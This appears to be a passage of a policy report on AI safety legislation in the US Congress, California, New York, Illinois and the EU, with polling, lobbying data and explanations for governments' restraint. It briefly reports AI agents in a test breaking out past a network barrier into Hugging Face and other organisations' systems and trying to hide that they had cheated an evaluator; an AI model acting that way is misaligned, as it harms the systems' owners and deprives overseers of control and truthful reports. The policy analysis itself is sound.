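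When members returned, they turned to other matters. The hearing Obernolte hoped for in November appears not to have taken place, and on 1 December Trahan was still revising the text. That day the House debated a bill to speed up permits for energy and construction projects (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). Members were also negotiating limits on chip exports to China for the defence bill, and those limits may become law before any duty on developers does.

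The session ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A simple majority passes a bill in the House, so a united party needs no Republican votes there. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a united party would still need four Republican votes.

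Four looks achievable, because Hawley and Kennedy have already written safety bills, and Cruz and Thune have said they see room for a law on the most serious risks. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who favours much stronger regulation, also thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes.

The veto is a much bigger obstacle. Congress can override one only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If every Democrat agreed, they would still need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's 44, and up to 31 Republican representatives, fewer than one in five. The Senate is the harder chamber, and each Democrat who voted no over the terms on state law would raise the number of Republicans needed.

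No AI safety bill has reached Trump to sign or veto. In September he said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign one. But the accord he signed two weeks later acknowledges that its steps might one day become law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. According to the Associated Press, that framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill confined to those subjects might be signed without making any frontier model safer.

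Congress also has ways to work around a veto. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that fund the government or the military, which a president is reluctant to reject. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Committees can also hold hearings, which the president can't veto, and question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests and the models they are training. Wiblin thinks these methods won't be enough, and that overcoming a veto on strong rules would probably take another shock at least as great as that breach.

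Democrats must also decide who will write the bill. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado senator, has proposed a select committee on AI, which would avoid dividing the subject among many committees again. Cruz says taking it away from his committee and others "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House are lobbying against a similar panel there. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a position. His spokeswoman promises an ambitious agenda in January.

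Proposals of very different strength will compete for floor time. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and new state laws would give developers a stronger reason to accept a federal law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, already sees pressure from the states as a reason for optimism.

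A requirement to report incidents has the best chance of becoming law. It appears in the FRONTIER Act, in Warner's bill and in a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Trump's task force is considering something similar. Giving officials the power to stop a model is less likely to survive a veto, because they could use it to delay the companies that Trump has promised not to stifle.

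## The laws in force in Europe and the American states

Frontier developers already have binding safety duties in California and the European Union. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. The Commission can also act against a model on the market, though so far it has only asked questions.

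### California's veto and the law that followed

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, as well as some expensive modifications of existing models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to set up governance programmes before training began and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that operators of large computing clusters would also have had duties, including checking their customers. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

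Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. Compute thresholds do have this weakness, but it can't fully explain the veto, because the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to rich companies. The two differ mainly in how much they require of those companies.

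That law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large developers face civil penalties, so a start-up that crosses the threshold has some duties but faces no fine for ignoring them.

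A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must then follow the framework, which makes a voluntary pledge legally binding. But the developer writes the framework itself and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

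SB 53 covers internal use better than most product law. A developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, about every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Even a quarterly summary could arrive after the company has moved on to a newer model.

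Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as in the FRONTIER Act)
- loss of control that causes death or injury
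- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last of these, which concerns deception, could apply. The agents tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the company could argue that getting past a network barrier isn't deception, or that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased. The breach may therefore not have been reportable in California, even though it prompted much of the year's legislation.

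The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection may prove more useful than the fines, because a regulator that relies on company summaries has few other ways to learn what the summaries omit. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited". That seems fair, because the state can punish a company for concealing a danger or breaking its own rules, but no official has the power under the law to stop a model.

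### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, has the same size thresholds and much the same duties as California's law. Illinois followed in July. The table, which draws on the statutes and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), shows the main differences.

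| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

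Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This registration rule resembles a licence, but filing doesn't depend on whether the model is safe. The items the law lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. In Illinois, a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A legislature that later wanted a real licence could add a safety condition to the existing filing.

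New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can write rules, so it may be able to fill in details without waiting for legislators.

Illinois went furthest on outside checks. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, can see unredacted documents, and writes a report that the company publishes with redactions. The White House accord requires no such publication. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, including the company's own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

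CSIS found that legislators in California and New York both added outside evaluations to their bills and later removed them. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack the technical expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience. That shortage is a good reason for the delay until 2028, though by then the models may differ greatly from those the legislators had in mind.

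### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts general-purpose models by training compute. At 10^23 operations, a developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25, the law treats the model as posing "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials should hear of the model before its release.

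The Act describes these duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

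Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of four systemic risks the Code requires signatories to assess. The Code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category whether or not it involved deception or caused a billion dollars in damage.

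The Code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing as a duty under the AI Act itself, but CSIS reads the Act as letting developers choose between internal and external evaluation. That difference would matter in a dispute with Meta.

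In 2026 the EU postponed some other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring. It also gave systems already on sale until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the same changes ban, from that date, systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. The changes did not delay enforcement of the duties on frontier models. Some older models have a transitional period, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

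### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can "request", in the Commission's word, that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refused would risk the fine. The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only if these fail.

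The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems.

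On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't fix that, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

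Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The investigations could depend on whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could punish a containment failure but could not order better containment beforehand.

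The AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. METR's study of just one developer, Anthropic, took 11 weeks, so a team of this size could probably examine a few developers closely but not the whole industry. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, agrees and would concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

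One reason for caution is that the first big case will test an untried law against companies with excellent lawyers. Another is that President Trump has already threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that talk of human extinction could be part of the companies' marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. She sees today's risks mainly in cybersecurity. The EU's powers over frontier models are the strongest described so far, but the commissioner responsible has not endorsed the most extreme fears about these models.

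### How a compute threshold works and how it ages

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, or weight, for every word or piece of a word it reads. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, come from using the parameter to make a prediction. The other four or so come from working out how to adjust it afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 17 trillion word-pieces therefore needs:

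6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations

This puts it just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 16 trillion word-pieces, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, which is just under it, although the two models would be almost equally capable. To reach the American states' threshold, the developer would need ten times as much computing, for example by roughly tripling both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

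Such a rule is attractive because a company chooses both numbers before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Outsiders can also roughly check whether it applies. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, which is hard to hide from the suppliers of the chips and electricity. A capability threshold, which some of the companies' own proposals use, can be applied only once there is a model to test.

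But as computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed compute threshold, including some far behind the frontier. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted about fifteen models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, and three trained with more than 10^26. The real numbers are probably higher, since outsiders have to estimate the training compute of models whose developers don't publish it.

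Better methods let developers get the same ability from less training, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. This was Newsom's objection. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that rivalled much more expensive ones in January 2025, reportedly cost about $6 million, although the experiments that led to it cost far more. The state laws partly address this by counting the computing used for later refinement as well as the original training. They don't count the computing used to run the model, which also makes it more capable, or the number of copies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because there were hundreds of them.

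The EU lets officials designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's method is faster and gives officials more discretion, which companies may reasonably dislike.

A crude threshold is tolerable when crossing it only requires paperwork, because including a harmless model by mistake then places little burden on its developer. It would be a poor basis for banning a model, because it measures the amount of computation used in training rather than what the resulting model can do.

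### One model from training to release

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU's Code. It plans to train a model with 320 billion parameters on 55 trillion word-pieces, which takes about 1.06 × 10^26 operations, enough to cross both thresholds. During testing, the model breaks into a European company's server, but nobody is hurt. The table shows how both regimes would apply to this case.

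| Stage | What California learns | What the Commission learns | Who could say no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training begins | Nothing specific; the company's general framework is already public | That the model is under development | Nobody |
| Staff use the model | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, about every three months | What the company shares in dialogues | Nobody with a clear legal power |
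| The model breaks out of a test | Possibly nothing; a report within 15 days if the incident meets the definition | A report within five days if the breach is serious | The Commission could demand safeguards, on its disputed reading of the Act |
| Release | Summaries of risk assessments, published by the day of release | Documentation and, if it asks, access for its own tests | Nobody in advance, since neither regime requires approval |
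| Public use | Reports of critical incidents | Reports of a wider range of incidents | The Commission could ask for a restriction, withdrawal or recall |

From January, New York and Illinois would have the company's name and address on file before training began. They would also require an incident report within 72 hours, but they define an incident almost as California does, so the company might not report the break-in to them either.

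The fines differ much more than the duties do. In California, the company would risk at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of its revenue. In the EU, it could owe $60 million. That is a significant fine, but a company that expects to earn billions from being first might still accept it.

A European recall would also leave the model running everywhere else. The company could keep selling it in the United States and using it to develop its next model. Critics of the Act can fairly say that Europeans would lose access to the model and gain little protection, at least if it can reach European servers from California. The power to recall a model is more useful as a threat, because a developer that wants European customers has a reason to fix a problem before release.

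The threat disappears if the company keeps the model for its own research, as Anthropic has done, and never releases it. California would still receive its quarterly summaries. The Commission might receive a notice, or nothing if the Act covers only models on the market. Neither would have a clear power to stop the company from using the model to build a more capable one.

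## Why governments have not acted: the explanations tested

Some governments have done more than others. The European Commission can require developers to reduce the risks of models on the market, and California can fine large companies that break their own safety frameworks. The US federal government relies on a voluntary testing scheme and a pledge. Britain funds the AI Security Institute, but more than 125 British legislators are still asking for binding rules. African governments have barely discussed superintelligence.

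None of these governments requires developers to get approval before training a frontier model, and none has clear legal power to stop a company from using one internally. They all depend on the companies for most of their information.

Two things therefore need explaining: why every government stopped short of controlling training and internal use, and why the US federal government did less than California or the EU. A cause that affects all governments equally, such as the difficulty of the science, could explain the first but not the second. The table lists what we would expect to see if each of the usual explanations were right.

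| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Officials don't believe or understand the prospect | Those who learn about it act, and those who doubt it don't |
| Proof arrives too late | Governments act soon after strong evidence appears |
| People neglect catastrophes that have never happened | The public worries less than experts do, and rules deal with familiar harms |
| A few rich firms bear the costs and lobby | Bills get weaker in the ways the firms want, despite public support |
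| Legislatures are slower than the technology | Executives, which can act in days, do more than legislatures |
| Governments fear losing a race | Countries with leading developers regulate least, but guard their lead |
| Restraint is reasonable | Governments that hold back study the risk and say what would change their minds |

### What American voters want

American polls show that voters support AI rules, so voter opposition does not explain why politicians have not passed them. The figures below come from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which reported a YouGov survey; Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), which quoted Gallup; AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026); CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll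 finds* (2026), which covered a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Source | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios | 18–21 July 2023; 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gold | September 2025; US adults | Whether government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | 80% yes |
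| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | A series of choices between two policies for advanced AI | Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow down; very few would stop it completely |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
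| Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October 2026; US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 2023 and June 2026 polls came from the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, but pollsters with no such position found similar results. The 2023 poll found support for slowing down three years before the breaches, so politicians had plenty of time to notice it.

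Polls show less support for a halt than for safety standards. When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of development, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% to slow down, 14% to keep the present pace and 5% to go faster. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, a much smaller majority than the one for safety standards.

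Voters support rules, so they are not the obstacle, but their support has had little effect on how they vote. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the voter backlash in November 2026. Until recently, a member of Congress could therefore ignore the polls for years without losing a seat over it.

### Disbelief and ignorance

Officials who don't expect AGI have little reason to prepare for it. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to Congress that people in policy conversations often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' engineers pursued it as a serious goal. Fisher and Severini quote her as evidence that perceptions differ widely. This explanation fits British parliamentarians best, since many had never heard the argument and between a third and a half signed ControlAI's statement after a briefing.

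Elsewhere, how seriously policymakers take the risk often doesn't match how much they act on it. The EU has strong legal powers over frontier models, although its technology commissioner has not endorsed the most extreme warnings. The US defence department accepted that AI might be imperfectly aligned and chose to go faster. Dozens of members of Congress demanded urgent action in September 2026, but neither chamber had passed a safety bill by early December.

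So believing in superintelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for officials to write useful rules. Belief probably matters more for the strictest measures, because someone who worries only about hacking has no reason to make companies ask permission before training a model.

### Proof that arrives too late

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says governments are likely to act either too early or too late, because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. It calls this the "evidence dilemma".

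Governments clearly respond to strong evidence, which appeared twice in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came in April, and Trump signed the order on voluntary testing two months later. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and within four months two states had sued the company, the Commission had questioned it, six companies had signed the White House accord, and members of Congress had introduced several bills.

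However, the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, before either event. Washington responded to the evidence with voluntary measures, although the same facts could have supported a law. The dilemma therefore explains the timing of government action better than its content.

A lack of evidence is a poor reason to reject reporting duties, because reporting produces that evidence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 partly so that legislators could later use what they learned to write better-targeted rules. Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty, which left the government with less information for later decisions.

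### Catastrophes that have never happened

Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, thinks there is a more basic problem than slow evidence. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener 2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which people use up a shared resource, such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, but they cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

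Wiener gave three causes of neglect in a lecture on the subject, according to a summary from the Cambridge research centre CSER. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and here there is none (the "unavailability heuristic"). Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths ("mass numbing"). And the threat of punishment or damages does little to deter people from risking a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it, or that would leave no court to hear the case ("underdeterrence"). Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks.

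That explanation doesn't fit American opinion on AI very well. Quinnipiac found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the July 2023 poll, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans already thought AI could eventually pose such a threat. One reason may be that films have given people examples of a threat that has no historical precedent. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press poll brought up *Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

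Still, people can say they are "somewhat concerned" without having to do anything about it, and 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, against 33% who worried more about autonomous agents. Wiener's account fits governments better than it fits the public. Officials have mostly written rules for the kind of harm they have already seen. The National Security Agency's benchmark measures only hacking ability, and the European commissioner sees today's risks mainly in cybersecurity.

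### Lobbying and election money

AI safety rules impose costs on a handful of rich companies, and each has a strong reason to fight the rules. The benefits are spread across the whole population, and few people would gain enough individually to hire a lobbyist. When costs and benefits are distributed this way, one would expect organised interests to beat public opinion.

The lobbying sums are small for companies of this size. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million, a difference that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to the companies' different accounting methods. By the watchdog's count, each company had its highest quarter on record, and together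 they had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. They are catching up with older technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

Some of the lobbying had aims other than blocking rules. OpenAI's topics included oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Anthropic's ranged from chip exports to the order renaming AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thought the companies were lobbying as much for government support as against regulation.

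Election spending was much larger and came from both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received about $40 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic does not allow its money to be spent on elections, although its chief executive gave $1 million of his own.

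Counts of the total spending differ. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's figures probably include spending that the tracker leaves out.

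The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future aimed to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress, it failed in that seat. Its campaign may still deter state legislators from sponsoring AI laws, since they now know they could face similar spending against them.

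Leading the Future then turned mostly to safe seats. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The win rates are therefore misleading. Of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The Republican senator in South Carolina on whom Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest spending on a competitive race, lost. The defeat doesn't prove that voters were punishing the AI industry, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to the Straits Times' *US midterms*.

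Election money can't explain the earlier inaction. Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started in August 2025. By then Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Trump had repealed Biden's reporting requirement.

The history of the bills is better evidence of industry influence than the spending totals. California's SB 1047 failed after companies strongly opposed it. New York cut the maximum fines in the RAISE Act to a tenth of their original level, and both states dropped outside evaluations from their bills. The White House shortened its proposed period of early access to new models after companies objected and the investor David Sacks phoned the president. In each case the rules moved towards what the industry wanted, and access to officials seems to have mattered more than advertising.

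This pattern has exceptions. Illinois adopted yearly outside audits in July 2026, when lobbying was at a record high. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws.

### Legislatures and the speed of AI

Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He argues that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He accepts that governments often have good reasons to move slowly, because they have grave powers that they shouldn't use hastily. He judged the official actions under way in June 2026 to be at least a year behind the technology.

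The laws in force support him on timing, since the EU needed two years to begin enforcing its rules for frontier models and Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028.

But slowness doesn't explain why some governments do so much less than others. California went from a veto to a signed law in a year. The US executive acted within days in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's newest models. According to Kommersant's *FT* (2026), it later lifted those limits, and reportedly also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. But the same administration chose voluntary measures for everything else. In the Senate, Rand Paul and Ted Cruz each stopped a bill by objecting to a quick vote. Both had reasons to object, and a faster procedure would not have changed their minds.

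Legislatures can also make up for their slowness by delegating, as the EU did when it let officials designate models below the compute threshold.

### Fear of losing a race

Trump, Speaker Johnson and Cruz have all argued that strict rules would help China. If this fear drives policy, countries that have leading developers and a powerful rival should regulate least. The US federal government and the EU both match this prediction. California is a partial exception, because it has most of the leading American developers and still passed a law. But a governor isn't responsible for national defence and would get less blame if China pulled ahead.

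The fear may also make officials less willing to slow down as they learn more about AGI. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI will transform society is itself a source of pressure to develop it first. Campaigners who convince a minister that superintelligence is coming may therefore get the opposite of what they hope for.

The public shares some of this concern. Quinnipiac found that 69% consider it important to keep competing with China on AI, although 81% would put safety ahead of staying in the lead. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 people, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), registered voters split almost evenly on whether to coordinate with other countries or act alone. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, while the same share of Republicans preferred to act alone.

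The soundness of the race argument depends largely on what agreements between states could achieve, but it is easier to check whether politicians really act on it. A government afraid of losing its lead should make companies protect their model weights, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without training it. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing them, and says nobody in Congress likes this. Yet Congress has not made companies fix the problem. Politicians may sincerely fear China, but that fear may not fully explain the lack of rules.

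### The case for restraint

Governments may also have held back because that was the right decision. One argument for this is that the danger is speculative. According to an essay in Noema, extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about how intelligence and technology develop and because a superintelligence would face many physical limits. The essay also predicts that researchers will have several natural opportunities to reduce the risk by working on more tangible problems.

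The philosopher Huw Price replies to such arguments in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) with a rule from safety engineering. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule is a good reason to monitor the risk, but it doesn't show which precautions are worth taking. A sceptic can also object that nobody knows the probability, and that under the same rule we would have to take any sufficiently terrible story seriously.

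More facts about today's models may not settle the disagreement over existential risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. They differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't officials, but if officials disagree in the same way, a government that says it is waiting for evidence should say which forecast it is waiting to check.

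The other argument for restraint is that early rules backfire. Amodei makes this case well, though he now wants binding rules. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary policy. A company that fixes a rigid list of safety requirements in advance may well put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter little, while the list misses some of the biggest dangers. Laws are also harder to rewrite than company policies. Amodei thinks these problems justified asking only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, but that the risks are now clear enough to justify more. A sceptic could answer that the risks of 2028 are as unclear today as the risks of 2026 were in 2023 and 2024.

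Newsom gave reasons for his veto and then signed a narrower bill, which fits this explanation fairly well. Paul's request for a study committee fits too, although the Senate also didn't take up Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which was itself largely a study. The White House fits worst, because Trump called the danger a hoax while the evidence was still coming in.

### Which explanation fits which government

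Industry influence and fear of losing the race best explain the White House's inaction, but they are hard to separate. Sacks is an investor, and he made an argument about innovation when he phoned the president, so either factor could have decided the matter. The restrictions on Anthropic's models suggest that national security sometimes takes priority, because they hurt a leading American company. But they are weaker evidence than the request to OpenAI, because Anthropic is the developer most associated with calls for regulation, while OpenAI's president helps to fund the campaign for lighter rules. OpenAI, however, received only a request.

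Disbelief probably explained much of Congress's inaction until mid-2025. Since September 2026, the main obstacles have been the Senate's procedures, the dispute over state laws and the likelihood of a veto. Nobody can measure how much election money adds to these obstacles, because a member who decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record of that decision.

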